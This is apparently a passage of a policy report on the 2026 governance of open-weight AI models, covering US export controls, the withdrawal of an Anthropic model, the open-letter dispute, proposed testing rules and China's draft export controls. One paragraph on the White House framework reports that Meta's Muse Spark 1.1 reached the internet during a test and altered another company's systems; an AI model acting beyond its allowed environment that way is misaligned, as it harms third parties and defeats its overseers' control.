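American export rules have been much looser for models that anyone can download. They generally don't apply to software or technology that its owner has published. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration created the first controls on model weights but, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, kept a broad exclusion for public ones. Only closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations needed a licence.

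Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes another exemption, for closed models trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open model, so the controls would have covered fewer closed models as open models improved. This makes sense if the aim is to protect only capabilities that foreigners can't already get by downloading an open model.

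The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule and stopped enforcing it, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that the practical reason for exempting open weights is that nobody can contain their distribution after publication.

CEPA's *Curbing Code* recounts that the Clinton administration reached a similar conclusion about encryption software in 1996, when it loosened controls because they left people abroad less secure and hurt American companies. It also reports that another Commerce Department agency has since advised against restricting the open weights available when it gave that advice, while keeping the option to do so later.

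### Withdrawal as a form of oversight

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown. UK AISI later found that it performed close to Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. Opus 4.6 was one of the eight models that could write the exploit in Amazon's report, so GLM-5.2 could probably have written it too. A letter from Lutnick could not have removed GLM-5.2 from the computers of people who had downloaded it.

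Withdrawing a closed model is therefore most useful when the model can do something dangerous that no open model can. Mythos 5 may have been such a model, since Anthropic said it could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other. But the technique in Amazon's report apparently did not unlock those abilities. If Anthropic's tests were right, the shutdown gave little protection against that technique, and it deprived American security teams of Mythos 5 for two weeks.

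The 19 days did give Anthropic time to add the new classifier, which applied to every user at once, unlike a fix to a downloaded model. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

The speed of withdrawal also makes the power easy to abuse. The government published no criteria, and National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that the order never appeared in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over military use of its models, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that dangerous models probably do need government approval, but that this order was too arbitrary for anyone to tell whether its motive was safety or revenge.

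Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, under a law with a fair and transparent process. That process would be too slow for a severe flaw, so the government would still need emergency powers. An emergency order could expire after a few days unless officials gave their evidence to a court or an independent reviewer.

### Whether foreign customers moved to open models

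At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned that American companies would suffer if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. Officials in Europe and other allied countries told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington.

Suppliers saw the order as an opportunity to promote alternatives. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) points out that Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as a model without borders, that Rio de Janeiro's city government released a model built on Qwen a day later, and that the Japanese company Sakana promised frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, told customers to use open-weight models to control their own fate.

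Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was coincidence. The order may well have affected the advertising, but training a model takes time, so Z.ai must have been preparing GLM-5.2 long before 12 June. Chinese open models had also been gaining traffic on OpenRouter since late 2024. These examples show that suppliers thought customers were worried, but not how many customers left Anthropic or OpenAI. The low price of Chinese models would have attracted many customers anyway.

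Open models also protect customers less than advertised. A company that rents GLM-5.2 from a host can lose access if the host withdraws it, though it can move to another host or run the model itself. Thorbecke observes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing has made clear it could stop the supply of new versions. Switching to a Chinese model also carries legal risks, because sending data or technical help to its developer can break American export rules.

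### Where export controls can still reduce the risk

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer now at the Law Reform Institute, thinks export controls can still help with open models. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so export controls can plausibly work only where the model still depends on something the government can reach: the chips that train it, the closed models it learns from, the decision to publish, and the servers that run it.

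Chips are the most promising. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the November rule covers datacentres outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It requires a licence above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An NVIDIA H100 counts for about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. Running at 40% of their rated speed, they could repeat DeepSeek V3's training in

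3.4 × 10²⁴ ÷ (760 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁷ seconds,

or a little over four months. Kimi K3 uses almost three times as many parameters per token, so training it on the same amount of text would take about a year. The threshold is therefore low enough to slow a company that wants to train a model of K3's size on rented chips. A company could try to split the work among several smaller datacentres with a method like DiLoCo, but the rule counts linked datacentres together.

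The possible delay follows from the earlier formula for how long a follower needs to catch up. If controls halve a follower's compute, they add

ln 2 ÷ ln g years

to its wait, where g is the yearly improvement in training efficiency. That is nearly eight months if g is 3 and two months if g is 60. Either would be valuable next to the 4 to 7 months that UK AISI measured for cyberattack skills. But the estimate assumes that followers can't make up the loss with distillation, smuggled chips or Chinese ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of chip controls failed to open a lasting gap and may have pushed China to build a cheaper industry of its own. The new rule took effect only on 19 November, too recently to have affected any released model.

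Controls on access to closed models could make distillation harder, but nationality is a poor test because users can disguise their location and an American can pass answers to anyone. A licence requirement for named Chinese developers would be easier to follow, and Anthropic could look for large-scale querying by those developers instead of checking every user's nationality. The developers could still collect answers through intermediaries, and the government would still have to persuade a court that access is an export.

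The government could also require American developers to get a licence before publishing a model's weights. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights are protected speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free speech protections. A larger problem is that the best open models are Chinese, which the licence would not cover. Blocking the release of Amazon's Ergo would have denied little capability to an attacker who could already download K3.1 Pro.

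Once a model's weights are public, export controls can restrict little. They could stop an American company from hosting the model for certain foreign customers, but those customers could look for a host elsewhere. Just Security also notes that export controls do little about misuse inside the United States. The attack on Firefox with GLM-5.3 cost about $1,000 per version, and a criminal in the United States could run it without exporting anything.

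## The 2026 dispute in Washington over open weights

Because the government can do little about weights once they are public, American officials began to consider acting sooner. Kimi K3 added to the pressure in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the administration weighed sanctions on Chinese developers that it accused of distilling American models. Other reports suggested that some officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

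Technology companies answered with an open letter defending open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among the signatories and describes Microsoft as the organiser. Willison thinks their fear of government limits was reasonable after what had happened to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic did not sign, and three days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a separate position. Both sides opposed a ban, but they disagreed about whether openness makes AI safer, and Anthropic wanted compulsory testing that the signatories had not asked for.

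### What the signatories argued

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, begins with cost. It argues that an organisation can run a cheap, specialised model for routine work and pay frontier prices only for the hardest problems, while start-ups and universities can build on a finished model instead of training their own. The experience of companies such as Revolut supports the argument about cost, even if some of the published savings are too high. But the signatories present open weights as a matter of American leadership and never mention China, whose developers supply most of the models behind those savings.

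The signatories also expect open weights to increase competition among model developers, cloud companies, chipmakers and application developers. Competition between hosts lowers prices but leaves the original developer with little income. The signatories want policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. These measures would help with some of the costs.

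Third, they argue that a customer with its own copy of a model has more control, because it can keep its data private, adapt the model and avoid being tied to one supplier. Anthropic's customers had just experienced the risk of relying on a supplier, when the June order left them without Fable 5 for 19 days.

On security, the signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Hugging Face's experience that month supports part of this argument, because closed models refused to analyse the attack on its network and an open one analysed it. That experience doesn't show whether defenders gain more than attackers when both can download the same model.

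Finally, the signatories warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Someone could breach or misuse those models, or they could fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. Private copies protect users if a supplier shuts down or a government orders a withdrawal, but they protect less well against a fault in the model itself. For instance, many of the models built on Qwen could inherit a fault from the original, and Alibaba would have no way to correct it in them.

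The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Yet they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". These positions are hard to reconcile, because if nobody can recall a released model, a government that waits for proof of harm can block later releases but cannot undo the one that caused it.

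### Whether open-source software's security record carries over

Much of the safety argument depends on a comparison with open-source software, which the signatories say has shown that transparency can be more secure than secrecy. Outsiders can read a program's source code, find a flaw and suggest a fix. The maintainers then publish a new version and users install it.

Weights are harder to check than source code. A reviewer can often point to the faulty line in a program, but nobody can read billions of numbers and see which ones make a model write insecure code. Fixing a model usually requires more training. A fully open-source model such as Olmo 3, whose training data is published, is more comparable to open-source software than Kimi K3 is.

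A bigger difference is in users' incentives to install a fix. Someone running an old version of a web server has good reason to update because they are the likely victim of its flaws, but someone using an AI model to attack others benefits from keeping the version without safeguards. Open-source software's record is therefore relevant to accidental faults, which users want to fix, but provides little evidence about deliberate misuse.

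Open weights still help safety researchers. O'Brien and colleagues could study how attackers remove safeguards because they had full access to the models they tested. But a better safeguard protects only future releases. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report that proposes several levels of access between open and closed, argues that developers should publish weights only with credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. It explicitly rejects precedent as a sufficient reason for openness, and the record of open-source software is such a precedent.

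### Anthropic's alternative to a ban

Anthropic calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. In its reply of 27 July, Amodei describes two main fears. The greater is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. Whether that government publishes the weights is irrelevant to this fear, since the most dangerous model might be trained in secret for an army. The other fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers didn't intend.

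Amodei argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would address neither fear, because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Anthropic supports three other measures:

- keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and stopping smuggling;
- acting against distillation on an industrial scale;
- requiring safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

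The first two are meant to slow Chinese developers. Amodei doesn't think distillation can take them past the American frontier, but says it can bring them within a few months of it. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI in July of illegally acquiring NVIDIA's most advanced chips. Moonshot also reportedly had an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 NVIDIA chips. If so, controls on chip sales would also have to cover rented computing.

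The two sides disagree less about distillation than their documents suggest. The signatories defend it as a common and legitimate technique, which surprised Willison, but they accept targeted legal action against unlawful copying of closed models. Amodei wants the same kind of action. Neither side says how a court should tell ordinary distillation from the unlawful kind.

### Attack and defence in biology

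Amodei's main objection to the letter is that wide access may help attackers more than defenders. The signatories discuss only cybersecurity, where a defender can use AI to find a flaw and fix it. In biology, Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. Regulators authorised the first vaccine within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence, but making and distributing enough doses took much longer.

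The difference in speed affects how useful the lag is. Suppose defenders start work when the first closed model gains a dangerous ability. Then

months without protection = months the defence takes − lag in months.

If open-weight models lag closed ones by four months, a software company that needs two months to fix a flaw and deliver the update would finish in time. If a biological defence took two years, even a seven-month lag, the top of UK AISI's range for cyberattacks, would leave 17 months without protection. The lag in biology may be different, but it would have to last for years to help much. Defenders might also not know which virus to prepare for.

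This is a good reason to treat biology separately from hacking, but it depends on assumptions that Amodei doesn't establish in his short reply. Making a virus also takes laboratory skill, and checks on DNA orders could still stop an attacker. Some defences, such as better ventilation and stocks of protective masks, work against many diseases and can be put in place before a particular virus appears.

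Filtering the training data might also let a developer publish a useful open model that knows much less about dangerous biology, at least until an attacker retrained it. Amodei does not rule this out, and the reply mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separate modules, which may make open weights safer.

Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle whether openness favours attackers. Tests can measure what a model can do, but who benefits also depends on how quickly hospitals and software companies respond, and on what attackers could already do without the model. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* assesses the letter against the standard of marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what attackers could already do. Researchers from Stanford and Princeton recommended that standard to policymakers in 2023. Neither the signatories nor Amodei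 estimated the marginal risk of releasing any particular model.

### How a testing rule could reach Moonshot

A testing law would be easiest to enforce against American developers, but the best open-weight models are Chinese. Congress could bar American websites and cloud companies from offering a model that hadn't passed, but Moonshot could still publish the weights on a Chinese site, and an attacker could download them from it. Amodei's objection to a ban on business use applies here too, because a test enforced only through legitimate American businesses would not stop people who ignore the law.

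The rule would still have some influence. Moonshot earns money when large companies host its models, so losing American hosts would give it a reason to accept a test. UK AISI and CAISI also assessed K3 before Moonshot published the weights, though no law required it. These incentives work better on a start-up looking for foreign customers than on a developer that depends mainly on the Chinese state.

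Amodei admits that testing would have to be global to be effective and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to agree. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because preventing them is in China's interest too. Cooperation seems plausible against a pandemic, which could spread to the country that allowed the model's release, but less plausible against hacking, which governments use against one another.

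Open weights would make one part of an international agreement easier. Once China had approved a model and its developer had published the weights, American testers could download them and check China's test results, which they couldn't do with a closed Chinese model. But they would discover a false or careless result only after everyone else had the weights too.

### Who gains from each position

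Anthropic sells closed models, and its first two measures would slow some of its cheapest competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed developers stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open models. It also reports that critics such as David Sacks see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would shield American AI companies but says this was never the goal. Compulsory tests would also apply to Anthropic's own models, and Amodei speaks favourably of industry proposals to exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities.

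Many signatories would also profit from the policies in the letter. NVIDIA sells chips to anyone who runs a model. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, while Together AI and Fireworks AI make money by hosting open models. DoorDash and Coinbase save money by using Chinese open models. Prime Intellect and Nous Research, which organise decentralised training runs, depend on governments continuing to allow open releases.

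OpenAI changed its position unusually quickly. On 22 July, Axios described it as sharing Anthropic's critical view of open models, but within days both OpenAI and Google had signed the letter. Signing did not require either company to publish its best models. Anthropic gave up an obvious commercial advantage by opposing a ban, so commercial interest can't explain every position in the dispute. Nor can it show whether a particular model is safe to publish.

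### The White House framework

The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), did not distinguish between open and closed models. It created a classified test of cyberattack ability, but no similar test for biology, and had the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The voluntary 30-day review applied only to those models.

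Officials presented the resulting framework to companies in a closed meeting on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covered only closed models and did not clearly define the "state-of-the-art" capabilities or national security risks that would trigger a review. During a review, the developer would store the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used the model. The framework included an explicit statement that it should not be read as restricting open models after release.

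The exclusion probably made little practical difference for Chinese models. The scheme relied on developers wanting to stay on good terms with the American government, and a source told Axios that China didn't care about that (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thought the exclusion could still give Chinese open-source companies a boost. Any boost was probably small, because a company could also avoid the review by declining to take part.

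The exclusion mattered more for American open models. During a cybersecurity test, a testing company's mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a plan to publish the weights is no reason to skip the tests a closed version would face. This is correct, because nobody could withdraw Muse Spark 1.2 once its weights were published.

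A review could also give defenders time. Another 30 days would have lengthened K3's 95-day lag by almost a third. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, opposed a compulsory system, arguing that regulation would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. That is a fair warning about detailed technical rules, but a requirement to give testers access before release wouldn't go out of date so quickly.

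The exemption may not have lasted. Officials at the August meeting said they were considering adding open models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to add them. But on 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework's text was still not public, so outsiders couldn't check which models it covered.

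The White House also had tools aimed more directly at Chinese models. Axios reports that the Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would effectively cut off unlicensed American access. An earlier draft policy would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. That would have pushed hosts to test models carefully, but it wouldn't have affected someone running a private copy.

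At the end of September, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed an agreement that Trump called morally binding. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that the companies promised to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. They want an independent committee to hold its first meeting by 31 January 2027. If the auditors get good access, they could find risks inside closed developers that no test of a public model would reveal. The agreement does not cover Chinese developers.

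### Bills in Congress

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, the bill most directly about open models, would promote American ones. Rep. Gabe Evans, a Republican, introduced it on 27 August, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10152*, 2026). A subcommittee approved it on 1 September, according to his office (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). It has not become law.

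The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would direct the Commerce Department to find and address barriers to the use of American open models. The department would also assess models from foreign adversaries for censorship, data and supply-chain risks, weak safeguards, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It would publish the findings and compare these models' cost, performance and use with those of American alternatives.

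Regular public assessments would help a company choosing between Qwen and Ergo. But the risk assessments Evans' office describes cover only foreign models, although an attacker could misuse an American open model just as easily. *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accuses the bill's supporters of double standards. The newspaper has an obvious interest, but it is right on this point. It may also be hard to define which models count as American, because Thinking Machines used a Kimi model in training Inkling.

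Two bills from July would do more to oversee dangerous models. One, described in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. An order against an open model could reach American hosts but not private copies.

The FRONTIER Act would require companies training the largest and most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept review by independent organisations. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the Act's duties depend on what a system can do, so publishing the weights wouldn't obviously exempt a developer. Representative Jay Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the House might vote on a combined AI package in December.

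### The safe-harbour trade and Cato's objection to restrictions

AI companies that cooperate on safety may break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Lawfare has discussed giving them a safe harbour, or legal protection, for responsible cooperation. In October, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposed offering this protection to companies that agreed to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. These companies could then work together against security threats, including distillation and theft of their models.

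The proposal addresses a weakness in the American supply of open-weight models: developers can't easily plan products around occasional releases timed to suit the company. The schedule would have to be fairly tight, however. If OpenAI published each of its best models a year late, the open version would trail K3.1 Pro by about nine months on Raschka's measurements. A shorter delay would make the open model more useful but take more sales from OpenAI's closed service, and OpenAI could refuse the trade if it valued antitrust protection less than those sales.

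The proposal's main safety benefit would be the independent evaluation, because it would happen while the developer could still keep the model closed. Evaluators would need to run a worst-case test like OpenAI's on gpt-oss, not just check the original safeguards.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees restriction as the greater danger. It argues that open and closed models suit different purposes, that cybersecurity worries apply to AI generally, and that limits on American open models would damage competition and the industry's position abroad. It also warns that reliance on closed models could make it easier for a government to interfere with people's access to information, a concern that the June order makes hard to dismiss.

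Cato cites a finding that open models achieve more than 90% of closed models' performance and presents this as a benefit. But if open models are that close in useful work, they are probably also close in some dangerous work. Cato doesn't explain what the government should do if a pre-release test finds a severe danger.

The Cato Institute's (2026) criticism of the White House framework is stronger. On 10 August, it objected that the public wouldn't know which companies the government reviewed, what criteria it used or which partners got early access. Some test questions have to stay secret, because publishing them could help attackers or let developers train for the test. But the rules for choosing models and acting on the results don't need the same secrecy.

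### What each proposal would let an overseer see or stop

| Proposal | What an overseer could see | What an overseer could stop | Effect on Chinese open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The open letter and Cato's position | What outsiders find after release | Little before harm occurs | None |
| Anthropic's compulsory tests | Cyber, biological and alignment risks before release | Release of a model that fails, if the law allows blocking | American hosts only, unless China cooperates |
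| White House framework, as of 4 August | Hacking ability of closed models whose developers volunteer | Nothing | None |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Published risks of foreign models | Nothing | Public warnings |
| "Kill switch" bill | Depends on other sources of information | Hosted models | American hosts only |
| FRONTIER Act | Risk plans, incidents and independent reviews | Little directly | Little, unless American authorities can enforce it abroad |
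| Safe-harbour trade | Independent evaluations of participants' planned open releases | Open releases that fail | None directly |

Of these proposals, only Anthropic's tests and the safe-harbour trade could reveal that a model is dangerous and so keep its weights private. The trade would cover only companies that accept it, whereas compulsory tests would cover every capable American model but require a well-staffed body to run them.

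The existing centre, CAISI, recently renamed CAISSI, is small. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that it received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That sum is a twentieth of the estimated cost of training one frontier open-weight model. The centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House.

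The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies a related problem with one plan for compulsory testing by the centre. The centre couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed a deadline. A closed-model developer could still withdraw its model when the results arrived, but an open-weight developer would need to wait for them before publishing.

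## China's draft export controls on its own open models

None of the American proposals could stop Moonshot AI from publishing a model, but the Chinese government could. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that officials can block a release, by law or by other means, and infers that they found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Chinese developers have released the strongest open-weight models since 2025, as Ferrari notes, so the Chinese government could reduce the world's supply more than any American law could. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on the weights of its largest and best models, but the draft's allowances for open releases are so generous that it may change little at first.

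### Encouragement and control in the same summer

Chinese officials had been discussing limits since June. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) describes options ranging from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. In early July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss foreign access to their best models. The most drastic option was to bar public release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Officials also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

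On 17 July, the day after Moonshot launched K3, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open source. (Chinese officials use "open source" for models that usually have only open weights.) Webster points out that openness was only the first of four points in the speech, and that the second was to "ensure security and controllability", although some observers took Xi's call for open source as a firm commitment. Within a week, the Financial Times reported that the ministry was consulting companies about controls on models, training data and chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

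A social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that departments had been working on the October draft since the first half of the year, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). The draft was therefore not a sudden reversal.

### What the draft covers

On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI, and the draft would ban the export of six of these and require a licence for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

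The most important entry for open models covers the core technology of large models, including weights, source code and training methods. A developer would need a licence to export these if the model met any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten when exported, on a measure such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

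No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold by 20 October. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest training runs took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the limit. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so reaching the threshold would take

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens,

or 160 trillion, almost 11 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

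The second threshold does cover K3, because it counts all 2.8 trillion parameters, including those not used for a given token. ChinaTalk lists only three other Chinese models above the threshold: ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen3.8. More will probably follow. A successor to DeepSeek V4 Pro would need to be only 25% larger to reach it, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion parameters. A developer could also avoid the rule by keeping a model just below two trillion parameters.

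The ranking condition is the vaguest. The draft doesn't specify whose ranking counts, and a place in the top ten on one measure could be enough. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro might have qualified through its popularity on OpenRouter alone.

According to The Straits Times, the size and ranking conditions apply to models trained on "important data", a legal category of information whose leak could harm national security or the economy. Two law firms, Jincheng Tongda & Neal and Akin, the latter in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), instead treat training on such data as a separate reason for control. On their reading, K3 would need a licence whatever data Moonshot used.

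### Allowances for open releases, and what is in force

A developer that open-sourced a restricted model could get an automatic licence. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the ministry promised such exports could go ahead once registered. The controls would not cover technology that is already public.

The controls would also not cover access through an API, a website or an app. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, though it might qualify for an automatic licence if the Chinese company owned the servers. If Qwen4-Max met one of the conditions, Alibaba could still sell access to it worldwide from China. Alibaba would need a licence to give the weights privately to an American cloud company, and might get a licence more easily if it published the weights for everyone instead.

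On 20 November, five days after public comments closed, Akin still described the catalogue changes as a proposal. But a new registration rule took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any technology on the list, which is separate from getting a licence. ChinaTalk finds no precedent for this rule in earlier revisions. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to rely on the proposed allowances before they become law.

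Under the final rules, a developer would apply for a licence through the Commerce Ministry's system, which involves both provincial and central authorities. If the licence for an open release were truly automatic, those authorities would have little to decide.

### The tiered approach

Cheung and Wang, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank, had expected China to move towards "tiered governance". They trace the idea to legal scholars, particularly Chen Bing of Nankai University, who proposed three tiers at a roundtable held by a court in May. The October draft has a similar structure but is more lenient in the middle tier.

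| | Chen's proposal | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Basic models | Developers file a notice | No licence under the new entries |
| Frontier models | Export controls and a security assessment | A licence, automatic for open releases |
| Most sensitive technology | Developers keep it closed, with narrow exceptions | An export ban on listed technologies |

The draft's bans depend mainly on a technology's purpose or its training data. They cover models trained on "core data", a more sensitive category than "important data", and AI tools that write malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure. They don't apply to every model above a set level of general ability, so the draft would not automatically block the export of China's best model.

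An open release would not get around a ban, because the automatic licence applies only to restricted technology. This could matter for a model like GLM-5.3, which is good at building exploits. It is unclear whether a general model with that skill would count as a banned tool for malicious code, a restricted tool for finding vulnerabilities, or neither.

Another scholar, Huang Li, would define the top tier by danger. Huang wants a list of models whose weights developers may not publish, including any that could help someone synthesise parts of a biological or chemical weapon. This would be closer to the concerns of Anthropic and other supporters of testing.

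### Why Beijing has reasons to do both

China's shortage of chips is one motive for openness, because foreigners who download a model run it on their own chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Published weights also help Chinese chipmakers, who need the help because their chips are weaker. Liang estimates that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from NVIDIA.

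Cheung and Wang add that banks, government departments and the army can run an open model offline, without relying on a supplier that might cut them off. But neither these users nor the chipmakers need the weights to be public, because a developer could share them privately within China.

Only the motives that concern foreign users require worldwide publication. A product director at Z.ai said the company had to publish its models to enter the American market because Americans would not accept its API. The government also wants influence in developing countries. In July, 29 countries joined a new AI organisation based in Shanghai, and Cheung and Wang see access to models as its main attraction. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries using these models will naturally accept the technical standards and rules that come with them.

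The ministry's stated reason for control is security, especially the risk of attacks on infrastructure by criminals or other groups. Charles Li of TeamT5 thinks Beijing also sees its models' hacking capabilities as a strategic asset (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). The ranking condition fits that second motive better, because a model that drops from tenth place to eleventh is just as useful to a criminal as before but gives China less of an advantage. In answers to reporters reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry also says it will remove outdated technology from the list.

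A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights has little effect on China's security, because most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a threatening scale and the United States already has better ones. The engineer underestimates smaller attackers, as the cheap attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3 show.

Webster doubts that fear of political dissent would lead to a clampdown, because China already monitors its internet closely. A cyber disaster traced to a Chinese model, or proof that a model could help create a new pathogen, seems more likely to change officials' minds. They may also expect American developers to run into such dangers first, which would give China time to hold back its next release. A delay would not help if people discovered a danger only after the weights were public.

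### Releases since the draft

Within a week of the draft, the state-linked account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and completed the procedures for open release and foreign licensing. MiniMax said its registration covered some recent and some forthcoming models, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). Observers have predicted since DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 that China would close its models, and the first weeks after the draft don't support that prediction.

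Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) notes that the announcement didn't name the model versions, the destination countries or any authorisation documents. Some headlines therefore overstated what is known by calling the registration an approval.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence of how Beijing is treating large releases for now. Moonshot built it from K3, which is well above the two-trillion line, and published the weights on 4 November, 19 days after the draft appeared. If Beijing had wanted to stop releases of this size immediately, K3.1 Pro would have been an obvious one to block. But the release doesn't show how officials will apply the final rules. ChinaTalk notes that developers have an incentive to publish large models before the rules are final, since technology that is already public would be exempt.

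Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of Qwen4-Max, announced later in November, looks more like a move towards closed models. But it is weak evidence of government pressure, because the company had changed course before. Earlier in the year it kept the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model closed, which Webster attributes to business reasons, and then it published its largest models again with Qwen 3.8.

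For now, China is most likely to keep allowing most open releases while building the means to stop particular ones. Officials could do this without a new law by making the licence for open releases discretionary instead of automatic. The ministry has not yet published all the details of how the allowances will work.

### What a Chinese limit would mean elsewhere

A limit on new releases would not affect existing copies, but companies such as Airbnb would eventually have to choose between an ageing model, a weaker one from another country and a closed service. The draft exempts APIs, so a Chinese developer could still offer its newest model through one, but customers would lose the control they get from having their own copy.

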